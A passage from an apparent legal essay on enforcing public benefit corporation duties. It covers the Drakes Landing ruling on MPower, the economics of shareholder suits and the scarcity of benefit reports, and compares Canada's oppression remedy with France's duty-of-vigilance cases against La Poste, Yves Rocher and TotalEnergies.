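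Suppose the delivery company is an ordinary Delaware corporation and two bidders want to buy it. One offers $50 million and plans to close the depot. The other offers $46 million and promises to keep the depot open and use the bypass. Once the directors have decided to sell, *Revlon*, the 1986 case about the noteholders, requires them to seek the best value reasonably available to the stockholders, so they cannot accept the lower offer for the sake of the drivers and the neighbours.

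Courts examine these decisions closely because directors and executives may favour a buyer who will keep them in their jobs, and because a buyer who gains control can outvote the remaining stockholders, who then lose the chance to be paid a premium for control. For the second reason, the rule also applies to some deals that are not sales of the whole company, such as an issue of new shares that gives one investor a majority.

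Delaware lawyers distinguish between a standard of conduct, which describes what directors ought to do, and a standard of review, which a judge uses to decide whether to intervene. Similarly, a university examiner ought to give every essay the right mark, but an appeal panel may change a mark only if no reasonable examiner would have given it. The panel may therefore let a mark stand without agreeing with it.

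Courts review directors' decisions under one of three standards. The business judgment rule is the most lenient and applies to most decisions. Entire fairness applies when directors or a controlling stockholder have a serious conflict of interest, and the defendants may have to show that both the process and the price were fair. Enhanced scrutiny falls between the two and usually applies to a change of control. Under this standard, the judge asks whether the directors pursued a reasonable goal by reasonable means, without substituting her own choice for theirs.

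### How MPower's lenders came to own most of the company

MPower Financing is a Delaware PBC that has lent more than $600 million to international students for study in the United States. The facts below are largely allegations from its stockholders' complaint.

In late 2024, MPower seemed on its way to making a profit. It hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but failed. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, owned 25.5% of MPower's common stock and had lent it nearly $109 million. Tilden Park had also chosen two of MPower's directors.

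On 20 January the two firms offered $15 million. Ten days later, with one day left before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added an option to convert their existing debt into shares. The final terms priced the shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round, in July 2021. If the firms used the option, their stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%, and everyone else's combined stake would fall from 74.5% to 15%.

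The board accepted these terms in principle but remained free to look for others, and the two Tilden Park directors did not vote. It then set up a special committee of three independent directors, with its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, to look for similar funding that would dilute the other stockholders less. Outside investors had nine days to review the company's documents and make an offer. MPower's lawyer and its chief executive recommended putting the deal to a stockholder vote, but one of Tilden Park's directors objected. A group of existing stockholders offered to raise $20 million, and Gordian turned them away. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and demand a vote.

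No vote took place. The committee approved the deal on 28 March 2025, and MPower borrowed about $28 million. The agreements gave the two firms the right to appoint a seven-director majority of the board and to block new share issues, new debt, mergers and changes in management.

Eleven investors, who together owned nearly 30% of the stock, sued the three committee members in August 2025 for breach of fiduciary duty, and the two firms for helping them commit it. One of the investors was Educational Testing Service, the non-profit behind the TOEFL test that many international students take. The investors mainly argued that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal, and named other lenders Gordian could have approached, including Sallie Mae and SoFi.

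### *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* on 29 July 2026 (Cook, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the decision as the first to address the fiduciary duties of a public benefit corporation's directors. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, more narrowly call it the first written decision on those duties in a change of control.

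Both sides accepted that the financing gave the two firms control, and that an ordinary company's board would have faced enhanced scrutiny. They disagreed about the effect of MPower being a PBC. Cook found that earlier Delaware cases are unclear about whether Revlon is a rule for directors or a test for judges, and he considered the effect of PBC status separately under each reading.

He held that Revlon cannot apply as a standard of conduct, because a director cannot be required to pursue only the highest price when section 365(a) requires her to balance price against two other considerations. But enhanced scrutiny might survive as a standard of review, because executives who are about to hand over control face the same temptations in a PBC as in any other corporation. Under what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a judge would ask whether the directors' balance fell outside the range of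 reasonableness.

Cook cites a 2014 article on PBC mergers by Frederick Alexander and colleagues, which suggested another approach. A court could ask whether the board had reasonably sought the greatest total value from a sale, but leave the board almost free to decide how to divide that value between the stockholders and everyone else. A judge could then punish a careless search for buyers without telling the directors how much weight to give each group. Cook did not choose between these approaches because he thought the safe harbour ended the case.

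The plaintiffs had to plead facts suggesting that the committee fell outside the safe harbour. They conceded that its members were disinterested, which left two questions.

The statute does not define when directors are "informed." Under the business judgment rule, the plaintiffs would have to show gross negligence, which in Delaware company law is close to recklessness, and they conceded that they could not. Under enhanced scrutiny, they would have to show that the committee's efforts to inform itself were unreasonable. Cook held that they failed even under that standard, because PBC directors must learn about three interests and the complaint addressed only the stockholders' financial interests.

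Cook used the test for waste to decide whether any sensible person could have approved the deal. Under this old and very demanding test, the company must have received essentially nothing for what it gave up, but MPower had received money it badly needed.

The committee members had therefore satisfied their duties, so the claim that the two firms had helped them commit a breach also failed. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) points out that the PBC safe harbour removes the breach itself, whereas Delaware's other protections for directors may spare a director from damages or a court order but leave a claim against anyone who helped her.

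### Nobody challenged the balance

The plaintiffs sued as if MPower were an ordinary company. They used the words "public benefit" once in their complaint, to describe the type of company, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). They alleged nothing about the students, MPower's mission or how the committee had weighed anything against the price. When the defendants relied on the safe harbour, the plaintiffs replied in a later brief that the record showed no balancing, so none had taken place.

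Cook rejected this argument because plaintiffs cannot add to a complaint in a later brief, and because these plaintiffs had offered no facts to support the argument. He noted that they had not used section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets stockholders inspect some of a company's records. If they had obtained the committee's minutes and found no mention of students, they would have had a fact to plead.

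As a result, nobody knows whether the committee thought about the students. Cooley (2026) observes that MPower won because the plaintiffs never pleaded a failure to balance, not because the record showed that the committee had balanced anything. The case is good evidence of how hard the safe harbour is to overcome, but it gives little indication of how a court would rule on a well-prepared complaint about the balancing itself.

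One sentence in the opinion could make such a complaint very difficult. Cook wrote that a plaintiff must plead that the directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests". Cooley takes this to mean that the plaintiff must plead a failure on all three. Morrison Foerster points out that a director might then defend herself by showing she had looked into any one of them. If that is right, a board could study the price carefully, never consider the students, and still count as informed.

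That reading is hard to reconcile with a duty to balance three interests, and both firms advise boards to record their thinking on each one. The sentence could instead mean only that a plaintiff must address the directors' whole task, not just one part of it. Cook did not need to settle the point because the plaintiffs had pleaded nothing about two of the three interests.

He also considered a board that made no attempt to balance at all. He wrote that a plaintiff might conceivably call this bad faith, but that section 365(c) seems to shield directors from damages for it unless they had a conflict of interest. That leaves a court order, which a stockholder would have to seek before the deal was done or while a judge could still undo it.

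The ruling gives directors more freedom. If the delivery company were a PBC, its board could accept the $46 million bid to protect the drivers and the neighbours, and stockholders could no longer win just by showing that the other bid was higher. Morrison Foerster reports that some lawyers call this feature of PBCs a "sweet pill", after the "poison pill" that ordinary companies use to fend off hostile bidders. But if the board chose the $50 million bid, the drivers and neighbours would have no claim, and the stockholders would have no reason to sue.

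### A complaint by MPower's borrowers

Suppose the new majority on MPower's board decides to stop lending to students from countries where the profit margins are low. A student who has finished her first year, one of the people MPower exists to help, cannot get a loan for her second and has to go home.

Her loan agreement and the laws on lending may give her some rights, but the PBC statute gives her none. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person on account of her interest in the company's public benefit. Because she owns no shares, section 367 prevents her from suing to enforce the balancing duty, and section 220 gives her no right to see the board's minutes.

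She could look for stockholders to sue over the decision, but the financing would make them harder to find. Delaware counts a plaintiff's shares on the day of the lawsuit. Once the two firms convert their debt, every other stockholder's percentage would fall to about a fifth of its previous level. An investor who owned 9% would then own about 1.8% and could no longer sue alone over the balancing decision. The eleven plaintiffs' combined stake would fall from nearly 30% to about 6%, still enough for them to sue together. Under the model legislation, which counts shares at the time of the disputed decision, later dilution would not matter.

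If these stockholders agreed to help, they would first have to show that the directors were conflicted or uninformed, or that their decision was beyond all reason. The two firms' right to appoint most of the directors would not prove a conflict, since, as Cook noted, being an investor's nominee is not enough by itself. The stockholders could inspect the minutes to see whether the board had discussed the students who would lose their loans. If it had, even briefly, the directors would probably count as informed. Choosing which loans to offer is an ordinary business decision, so the stockholders could not rely on the closer review that may apply to a change of control.

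The waste test would not help either, because it measures what the company got in return, and MPower would be getting higher profits. The statute's wording could support a broader test of whether any sensible person would approve of treating the students this way for that amount of money. But if a court reads it as a test for waste, a decision that harms other people but benefits the company will almost always pass.

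Even in the strongest version of the case, where the minutes never mention students, a court would most likely order the board to reconsider, and the board could comply without changing the policy.

### A complaint by the street's residents

The residents would do no better if the delivery company were a Delaware PBC. They would need 2% of the shares to challenge how the board balanced the interests. If the company were unlisted and worth $30 million, that stake would cost $600,000, or $15,000 for each of forty households. A derivative suit would also fail because they would have bought the stock too late.

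Even if they got past these rules, they would still have to overcome the safe harbour. The directors had read the manager's paper and discussed the noise, so they were informed, and a decision that saves the company money isn't wasteful.

The residents would have a better case if the directors had chosen the street to keep the lorries away from their own homes beside the bypass. Directors with a personal stake in the route might not count as disinterested, and if so they would lose the safe harbour. But the other stockholders gain from the cheaper route and would have little reason to join the suit.

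In California, a resident with a single share could start a benefit enforcement proceeding, subject to the ordinary rules on derivative suits. If the company had named the residents' association in its articles, the association could start one without owning shares. Either would lose on these facts because the directors did consider the residents, but could win if the board had never discussed the noise. If a case reached the exchange of evidence, they might see the manager's paper, which they could take to the local newspaper or the council.

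## Why are there so few enforcement proceedings against benefit corporations?

Few people entitled to begin a benefit enforcement proceeding seem to have done so. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody appears to have published a count of these proceedings.

### How many companies and how many suits

B Lab had listed 5,385 registered benefit corporations by April 2018, according to Winston's *Benefit Corporations and the Separation of Benefit and Control*. The list was incomplete because some states do not track which companies have the status. Nearly all of these companies are private. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) counts 19 public benefit corporations (PBCs) whose shares had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding SPACs, which are shell companies that go public in order to buy a business. In 2026 the law firm Weil reported that nearly two dozen Delaware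 PBCs were listed or about to list.

The best-documented lawsuit over how directors ran a benefit corporation is *Drakes Landing*, but its plaintiffs never challenged how the directors balanced competing interests. Weil describes Delaware case law on the duties of public benefit corporation directors as scarce, so probably no Delaware judge has yet ruled in writing on a claim that a board balanced those interests badly.

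A search for written decisions would miss many disputes. Delaware judges also rule orally from the bench, and trial courts in other states publish few of their orders. Shareholders' agreements can send disputes to private arbitration. An investor who writes to the board, gets a promise of change and drops the matter leaves no public record. Settling a derivative suit usually requires the court's approval, so those settlements do leave a record, though perhaps only in one courthouse's files.

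These gaps could hide dozens of disputes, but probably not hundreds, because lawyers who advise benefit corporations would cite any ruling they could find.

### What a shareholder can expect to gain

Suppose the delivery company is an American benefit corporation worth $50 million whose shares do not trade on any exchange. One investor owns 2%, a stake worth $1 million. She thinks the directors never properly considered the residents, and she wants a court to make them use the bypass.

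These figures are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works. Her lawyers will charge $300,000 to take the case to judgment, and in the United States each side normally pays its own. She has a one in five chance of winning, which is generous given how much freedom directors have. The court cannot award damages, and winning would lose her money because the bypass adds $110,000 a year to the fuel bill. If buyers value the company at ten times its yearly profit, the order makes it worth $1.1 million less, and her share of that loss is $22,000.

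Her average loss over many such suits would therefore be $300,000 plus a fifth of $22,000, or $304,400. With a one in five chance of success, she would sue only if she cared so much about the residents that the order was worth about $1.5 million to her, which is more than her whole investment.

A fee award could reduce the loss. FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* includes a provision that lets a court make the company reimburse the plaintiff's expenses in a benefit enforcement proceeding if it had no justification for the breach. Suppose she has an even chance of getting such an award if she wins, which gives her a one in ten chance overall of recovering $300,000. The company would pay it, and as a 2% owner she would bear $6,000 of it, so the award is worth $29,400 to her on average. Her expected loss falls to $275,000.

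The answer for the route does not change, because reimbursement can never leave her better off. Even if she were certain to win and recover her costs, she would end up $28,000 worse off. A lawyer who agreed to be paid only if the court awarded fees would not help much either. With a one in ten chance of payment, he would need an award of $3 million to break even on $300,000 worth of work.

A missing benefit report, by contrast, is an easy breach to prove. So suppose a suit over one costs $20,000, and she has a 90% chance of winning and, if she wins, an 80% chance of being awarded fees.

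| Complaint | Fee award | Her expected loss | What the order must be worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry route | None | $304,400 | $1,522,000 |
| Lorry route | Even chance if she wins | $275,000 | $1,375,000 |
| Missing report | None | $20,000 | about $22,200 |
| Missing report | 80% chance if she wins | about $5,900 | about $6,500 |

A fee award can therefore make it worthwhile for a shareholder who cares moderately about a clear breach to sue over it, but suing over how the board weighed people's interests would still cost far too much.

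Delaware's statute has no general ban on damages, so the calculation could in theory be different there. But a 2% owner benefits from only 2% of what a derivative suit recovers. With a one in five chance of success, her expected share would cover her costs only if the company stood to recover $75 million, and the company is worth only $50 million. Shareholder suits usually avoid this problem by using lawyers who take a percentage of what the company recovers. A lawyer on 25% would break even here if the company stood to recover $6 million. In the lorry case it stands to recover nothing, because using the street saved it money and only the residents were worse off. The MPower investors, by contrast, were suing over their own financial loss.

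In a 2013 economic analysis of the benefit corporation, Kyle Westaway and Dirk Sampselle worried about plaintiffs with too little motive to sue, such as the 2% investor, and plaintiffs with too much. The second group would include a rival company that bought shares to harass the business, or a shareholder who threatened a suit to extract a payment. An ownership threshold keeps out some of these people, but it also excludes a campaigner who owns one share and cares enough about the residents to lose money for them. In *ClientEarth v Shell*, the English judge counted that sort of commitment against the charity. The statutes rely on an investor who has a substantial stake and is willing to spend far more than she can get back.

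### Companies with nobody to object

Many benefit corporations may have no shareholder who would want to sue. Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, became a benefit corporation in California in 2012. In 2022 it announced that the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit, had received all its non-voting shares, 98% of the equity, and that a trust controlled by the founding Chouinard family held the voting shares. As Joo points out, this left only the collective, the trust and the board able to enforce the company's public benefit commitments. The trust elects the board, and the collective receives dividends from Patagonia.

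In June 2024 Patagonia gave ninety remote customer service staff 72 hours to choose between moving to one of seven cities and resigning with severance. The company's spokesperson said the team was heavily overstaffed. Patagonia's articles include the purpose of providing a "Just, Equitable and Supportive Working Environment", but the staff had no standing to argue that the ultimatum breached it. Joo says he chose Patagonia because it is the most reported-on Californian benefit corporation, not because it behaves particularly badly. A court might well have found that the company had done nothing unlawful. But there was a public dispute and a relevant promise, and no enforcement proceeding could follow unless the owners or the board wanted one.

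Other large benefit corporations also have very concentrated ownership. Winston recounts that Danone, the French food company, bought the American producer WhiteWave for $10.4 billion and turned it into the largest benefit corporation in the United States at the time. Such a subsidiary has no outside shareholders. The model legislation partly addresses this with its 5% rule for owners of a parent company, but Delaware's section 367 has no equivalent.

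Ownership does not seem to fully explain the lack of suits, since they did not appear when benefit corporations began to list their shares. Burba expected more disputes after Laureate Education, a for-profit university operator, listed in 2017. Nine years later, *Drakes Landing* concerned MPower, whose shares are not listed. The record of some twenty listed companies is too small to prove much, but it suggests that outside shareholders are necessary for a suit but not sufficient.

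Controlling owners also have an easier way to end a dispute over the public benefit, which is to remove the duty. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* notes that a Delaware PBC can become an ordinary corporation through a simple charter amendment, and that a company may also drift away from its social goals under investor pressure without changing its charter. A minority that supports the duty may therefore lose the vote before it has a case to bring.

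### Thresholds, deference and vague promises

The 2% ownership requirement is probably not the main obstacle. California sets no minimum shareholding, yet writers on the subject, several of whom teach in the state, do not describe noticeably more suits there than elsewhere. The MPower plaintiffs cleared the threshold easily. It probably matters most in a large listed company, where many people care about the mission but few own $2 million of stock.

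Deference to directors only partly explains why there are so few proceedings. The business judgment rule also protects directors of ordinary companies, yet their shareholders regularly sue them. A small chance of a large recovery may be enough to attract a lawyer to a dispute over money, but plaintiffs in a dispute about balancing have the same small chance of success and no recovery even if they win. Deference therefore deters suits more strongly in benefit corporations than elsewhere, both in Delaware and in the states that follow the model. Before *Drakes Landing*, Delaware lawyers could at least argue about how wide the safe harbour was. Since the ruling, a careful lawyer would probably put the chance of success below one in five.

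Joo thinks that vagueness would defeat most claims even if the right people could bring them. He argues that almost anything could count as "general public benefit", so a company can hardly fail to provide it. Patagonia's more specific purposes include causing "No Unnecessary Harm", and a judge would have trouble saying which harms are necessary. Delaware requires a specific public benefit, but this helps little because the state defines public benefit very widely and a company can satisfy the rule with a broad phrase.

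However, some promises are precise. Patagonia's articles also commit it to giving 1% of its annual net revenue to environmental groups, which an accountant could easily check. Again, only the trust, the collective and the board could sue to enforce this. The annual benefit report is just as easy to check, and in most states a far larger group of shareholders could sue over it.

### What the benefit reports reveal

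Shareholders cannot complain about decisions they have not heard of, and benefit reports are supposed to help inform them. In July 2014, J. Haskell Murray, a law professor at Belmont University, looked for the reports of every benefit corporation formed by the end of 2012 in Virginia, New York, California and Hawaii (*An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, 2015). He chose these states because they had early statutes and made companies' formation dates freely available.

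He started with 123 companies, of which 23 had already dissolved, merged or become inactive. Of the remaining 100, 76 had websites, and he searched every page on each site. He contacted the other 24 by email or LinkedIn, since the statutes require a company without a website to give its report to anyone who asks. Two replied, and both admitted they had not produced a report. He did all of this within a week so that companies would not hear about it and rush to write reports.

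Eight of the 100 companies had a report, while Murray had expected between 30% and 60% to have one. Leaving out the 22 that never answered, some of which may have been barely operating, would raise the figure only to about 10%. One company's representative explained that it had no report because it was still in "pilot mode" without revenue. The law makes no exception for that, and Murray took the explanation as a sign that the representative did not know the rule.

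That result came from a small sample of young companies, but a later search covering 1,530 benefit corporations also found that most had published no report and many had no website. The companies with excellent reports had usually been interested in social responsibility before they became benefit corporations, or held B Lab's certification.

For most of these companies, anyone could see that the report was missing, and a suit would have cost little. In Nevada, failure to deliver or post the report is itself a ground for an enforcement proceeding, according to Justia's *NRS 78B.030* (2017). Compliance therefore cannot explain the lack of suits over reporting, and it would hardly have stayed this low if shareholders had been using their right to sue. Some shareholders may not have known about the requirement, and others, such as a founder who owns the whole company, may not have cared. Customers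 often had more reason to care, but Murray notes that they could not have sued even if the company had admitted the breach in writing.

Penalties for failing to produce a report are also rare. Murray wrote in 2015 that a few states had set specific penalties, while Brakman Reiser's *A Tall Order*, an essay on Dorff's book, names Minnesota as the only state that has. Either way, in almost every state the duty to report depends on shareholders being willing to enforce it.

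Outsiders know even less about Delaware PBCs, which need not publish their reports. Murray's method would not work there, because a company with no report online may still have sent one to its stockholders.

### A young form

The best explanation for the lack of suits in the first few years after 2010 is probably that the legal form was new. Nearly a fifth of the companies in Murray's sample were gone by the time he checked, and most start-ups have no outside investors to have a dispute with. Winston wrote in 2018 that the form was still too new to evaluate reliably.

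The youth of benefit corporations becomes a weaker explanation every year. The oldest are sixteen years old, more benefit corporations have sold shares to investors, and AI developers worth many billions of dollars have adopted the Delaware form. If youth is the main cause, suits about how directors balance interests should begin to appear as disagreements build up. The MPower suit might be an early sign, but its plaintiffs would have had the same grievance in an ordinary corporation.

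### Companies that do what they promised

Benefit corporations may also attract few suits because most of them behave well. The status is voluntary, and a founder who chooses to take on a duty towards employees and neighbours probably cares about them more than the average founder does, and might treat them well without the threat of a lawsuit.

Michael Dorff's book *Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation* (2024) gives the most favourable account of how this could work. Dorff thinks the statutes reinforce good intentions better than they enforce duties, which is partly praise. According to Brakman Reiser, he proposes three methods for boards. A board could commit to meeting a minimum level of profit and a minimum level of social benefit. It could set a fixed rate for trading one against the other. Or it could pursue as much profit as possible within a fixed limit, which for the delivery company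 might mean no lorries on the street between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. A board using any of these methods would need to know how its lorries affect the people on the street, and the easiest way to find out is to ask them.

Brakman Reiser agrees that the forms help companies that want to behave like this. But she notes that Dorff expects such careful work only from "earnest" directors, and she is less optimistic than he is about the overall effect. Dorff doubts that lawsuits or disclosure rules will prevent "purpose washing", in which a company claims a social purpose to improve its image but does little to pursue it. His account shows how a company could comply without anybody suing, but not how many companies comply.

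B Lab's certificates are also a poor measure of whether a board balances people's interests. A company needs 80 points out of 200, with no minimum score in any category, so a strong result on management can make up for a weak one on pay. Joo contrasts Nespresso, the coffee brand owned by Nestlé, with Chris King, a small maker of bicycle parts. Nespresso won certification in 2022 although its published assessment withheld its lowest hourly wage. The next year Chris King, which had developed low-waste machining and replaced toxic lubricants with canola oil, failed to win recertification and stopped seeking it. These are two cases chosen by a critic, but they are enough to show the weakness of the measure.

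Winston argues that good intentions are unlikely to last because of what she calls "the separation of benefit and control". A long-standing concern in company law is the separation of ownership and control, in which managers run a business with other people's money and may not look after the owners. Over several decades, investors largely overcame this problem by making managers attend closely to the share price. The intended beneficiaries of a benefit corporation have no such influence. Managers must pursue the mission and shareholders must enforce it, but both do better financially when profits rise. Winston proposes that each company draw up a Public Benefit Plan with its intended beneficiaries, who would then help to monitor it. The street's residents could ask for the plan to include the limit on night lorries, and would know at once if the company broke it.

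Her argument implies that the mission will weaken even when nobody intends it to. Dorff's account suggests that a committed board can prevent this. The number of lawsuits can't show which of them is right, because both imply that there will be very few.

### How to tell compliance from obstruction

There may be few suits because there is little to complain about, because people with complaints cannot sue, or because those who can sue don't mind. On the duty to report, Murray's evidence rules out the first explanation. Nobody has comparable evidence on the duty to balance interests, because those decisions are recorded in private board papers.

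Researchers could ask a random sample of benefit corporations for the board minutes on decisions that obviously hurt somebody, such as closing a depot or dismissing staff. If most boards had discussed the people affected and changed some of their plans as a result, that would be much stronger evidence that proceedings are rare because companies comply. Companies with something to hide would refuse, so researchers would also need to count refusals.

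A change in the law would be more informative. If a state let employees and neighbours bring enforcement proceedings, and courts upheld many of their complaints, the earlier lack of proceedings must have been at least partly because the law had kept these people from bringing them. A rise in complaints alone would prove less, since some would be weak or vexatious. If very few people used the new right after learning of it, the companies were probably treating them reasonably well, or else the remedy was still not worth the trouble.

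Researchers could also look at complaints that do not depend on the benefit corporation statutes, such as noise claims, employment disputes and reports to consumer regulators. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* matched each listed PBC with twenty ordinary companies to compare their charters, and the same design would work for complaints. If neighbours and employees bring clearly fewer of these against benefit corporations, that would support good conduct as an explanation for the lack of enforcement proceedings. Founders who choose the form may already have run considerate companies, so it would also be worth comparing each company's complaints before and after it changed its status.

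## What happens where affected people can bring a claim themselves?

No American state appears to have let employees and neighbours in general bring enforcement proceedings, but Canada and France have come closer. Since 1975, Canadian courts have been able to hear complaints of unfair treatment by a company from some people who own no shares in it. Since 2017, anyone with a sufficient interest has been able to take a large French company to court over its plan for avoiding serious harm to people and the environment.

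### Canada's oppression remedy

Section 241 of the Canada Business Corporations Act contains the oppression remedy. It applies when a company or its directors act in a way that is oppressive, or that unfairly prejudices or disregards the interests of "any security holder, creditor, director or officer". The complainant does not have to prove bad faith. The court may make any order it thinks fit, such as cancelling a transaction, replacing directors or awarding compensation, and the complainant keeps whatever it awards her.

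Shareholders, bondholders, directors and officers may apply as of right. Anyone else must persuade the judge that they are a "proper person" to complain, which the Act leaves to the court's discretion. Most oppression cases are disputes among the shareholders of small private companies, but judges have also let some creditors apply, including employees whose employer owes them money. In *Downtown Eatery* (2001), a nightclub manager sued for wrongful dismissal. Before his trial, the two men who controlled the business reorganised it, which left the company that employed him unable to pay. The Ontario Court of Appeal used the province's version of the remedy to make the two men pay him personally.

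The manager won because the business owed him money. The residents of the lorry street are not on section 241's list of people whose interests count. Even if a judge decided that one of them was a proper person to apply, the judge would struggle to find that the company had wronged that resident as a neighbour.

### Why the bondholders lost in *BCE*

The leading case on the remedy is the Supreme Court of Canada's *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008). BCE owned the telephone company Bell Canada. Investors led by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan agreed to buy BCE, mostly with borrowed money, and Bell Canada was to guarantee the debt. According to Bennett Jones' *BCE Bondholders and the Oppression Remedy*, the shareholders stood to receive a 40% premium, while three series of Bell Canada's bonds lost 18% of their value. The holders of these bonds, or debentures, went to court. They argued,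 according to a commentary on Mondaq, that BCE and Bell had for many years led them to expect the bonds to keep their investment-grade credit rating.

York University's *BCE Inc v 1976 Debentureholders* (2008) sets out the two questions the Supreme Court asked. Does the evidence support the reasonable expectation that the complainant claims? If so, did the company violate it by conduct that amounts to oppression, unfair prejudice or unfair disregard? Another Mondaq commentary lists what a judge may consider in deciding whether an expectation was reasonable, including ordinary commercial practice, the relationship between the parties, any promises made, steps the complainant could have taken to protect herself, and the fair resolution of conflicts between the company's various groups.

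The bondholders lost on the first question. Osler's *Key lessons from the BCE decision* reports that the directors had considered their interests, and that the evidence did not support an expectation that the board would treat the bonds' trading value as a limit on the deal. The trial judge had attributed their financial loss to the terms they accepted when they bought the bonds. Professional investors can ask for a clause protecting them against a debt-financed takeover, but these bondholders had not obtained one.

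Quebec's Court of Appeal had taken a different view a month before the Supreme Court ruled. The buyers needed a court to approve the deal as fair and reasonable, and, according to Mondaq's *Fair to Whom?*, five appeal judges unanimously refused because it greatly benefited the shareholders at the bondholders' expense. They held that the directors should have considered how to soften the loss, even if the company had respected every contract. That would have brought judges close to reviewing the balance itself. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 2008 and left the balance with the directors. (The buyout collapsed that December anyway, shortly before the Court published its reasons.)

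If the residents could use the remedy, it would help them that courts consider what complainants could have done to protect themselves. A bondholder can read the terms before buying, but nobody offered the residents any terms when the company chose their street. But the remedy works best for people who already deal with the company, and they can often protect themselves by contract.

### The French duty of vigilance

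France chose its potential plaintiffs differently. The 2017 law on the duty of vigilance covers companies that have at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Such a company must publish and carry out a plan to identify the risks of serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment that come from its own business, its subsidiaries and its regular suppliers, and to prevent that harm. The plan has five parts:

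1. a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks;
2. regular checks on subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers;
3. suitable action to reduce the risks or prevent serious harm;
4. a system for receiving warnings, drawn up together with the trade unions;
5. a way of monitoring whether the measures work.

The French law creates two claims. Anyone who can show an interest in the matter may send the company a formal notice, wait three months, and then ask a court to order it to comply, if necessary with a penalty for each day of delay. Someone who has suffered harm that a proper plan would have prevented may claim damages. Parliament had also provided for civil fines, but the Constitutional Council struck them out before the law took effect because the duties were too vaguely worded to punish anyone for breaching them. Private claimants therefore had to do most of the enforcing.

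### La Poste's plan

La Poste was the first company to lose a case under the law. SUD PTT, a postal workers' union, objected to the group's use of subcontractors. Undocumented workers at depots of La Poste's parcel subsidiaries had gone on strike, and a subcontractor's undeclared worker had died after an accident at work in 2012. The union sent its first formal notice in July 2020 and sued in December 2021.

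In December 2023, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2023), the city's main civil court, ordered La Poste to improve four of the five parts of its plan. The main problem was the risk map, which named risks such as discrimination or workplace accidents in general terms, without saying which parts of the business caused them. La Poste had also ranked each risk after taking account of the precautions already in place, so it rated almost all of them as minor or under control. The court noted that the map left out road safety, although the company checked drivers' licences and alcohol levels. The map also left out illegal work, the union's main concern.

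The union had also asked the court to make La Poste publish a list of its suppliers, adopt specific measures against undeclared work, stress and harassment, and pay €50,000 for every day of delay. The court refused all three requests. On the specific measures, it held that a judge may check whether a plan contains concrete measures that fit the risks, but may not write them. One measure the union wanted was for La Poste to end its contract with any subcontractor caught using illegal workers. A press cutting in the union's evidence suggested that some undocumented workers had kept working at the same site after one such contract ended. The judges thought that whether to end a contract at once or begin with penalties was a strategic question for the company to work out with the people concerned.

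La Poste appealed, and in June 2025 the Cour d’appel de Paris (2025) confirmed all four orders. It explained that drawing up a warning system with the unions requires the company to share information and exchange proposals with them before it designs the system. La Poste had invited unions to yearly meetings and shown them slides, but it kept no minutes and could not prove that any such exchange took place. The union had not challenged the refusals, so the appeal judges did not consider whether the company's protective measures were good enough.

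In its press statement, La Poste (2025) described the ruling as only a partial confirmation and said it had already carried out some of the 2023 orders, which it had not contested. That suggests a better document, but it doesn't indicate whether subcontracted drivers work in better conditions.

### Damages for dismissed workers

In March 2026, the same Paris court awarded the first damages under the law. According to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), Kosan Kozmetik, a Turkish subsidiary of the cosmetics group behind Yves Rocher, dismissed 132 unionised employees between March and September 2018. The parent company investigated, and most of the workers accepted a settlement. Eighty-one of them later sued in Paris with their union, Petrol-Is, and two French campaign groups, Sherpa and ActionAid.

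The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's own summary, *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026), explains why most of them got nothing. Seventy-two had accepted the settlement, which covered the same harm, so they no longer had a legal interest in suing, which left nine. The Yves Rocher group argued that Turkish law applied and that the claims were out of time under it. The court held that the French rule applied even though the harm occurred in Turkey, because parliament had clearly meant it to cover harm abroad.

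The group's plans for 2017 and 2018 analysed the risks at its suppliers but not at its subsidiaries. The judges found that it knew enough to recognise the danger to union rights at the Turkish factory. In its defence, the group said it had responded immediately with an action plan in June 2018. The court took this as an admission that the group had the power to intervene, and concluded that a proper plan would have prevented the harm.

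According to the news agency report in Boursorama's *Devoir de vigilance*, six of the nine won €48,000 between them. The court's summary gives a total of €8,000, which is probably the amount for each person. The union received €40,000 and the campaign groups the one euro they had asked for. The total award, about €88,000, is less than the delivery company in the earlier example saves in a year by using the residential street. The workers had also wanted the group to correct its plan, but dropped this request after it sold the Turkish business in 2024.

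### TotalEnergies and its customers' emissions

The widest claim so far was against the oil and gas company TotalEnergies over climate change. The first letter to the company went out in October 2018, and the judgment followed in June 2026. Much of that time was spent deciding who could sue. A judge threw out the whole case in 2023, and an appeal court revived part of it a year later. As the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026) records, four environmental and anti-corruption associations could continue, with the City of Paris in support. Eleven other communes, a region and an association of mayors could not, because they lacked a sufficient interest. The appeal court also refused to let Amnesty International's French branch join the case.

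TotalEnergies' plan covered the emissions from its own operations, 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, but left out the 342 million tonnes that came mainly from customers burning its products. The company argued that it did not control its customers, and that climate change, as a global problem, fell outside the law. According to Boursorama's *TotalEnergies sommé par la justice de prendre en compte ses émissions indirectes* (2026), the public prosecutors had sided with the company. The court disagreed, because somebody will inevitably burn the oil a company extracts, and because TotalEnergies itself accepted that it could influence its customers' emissions through its investments and the mix of energy it sells.

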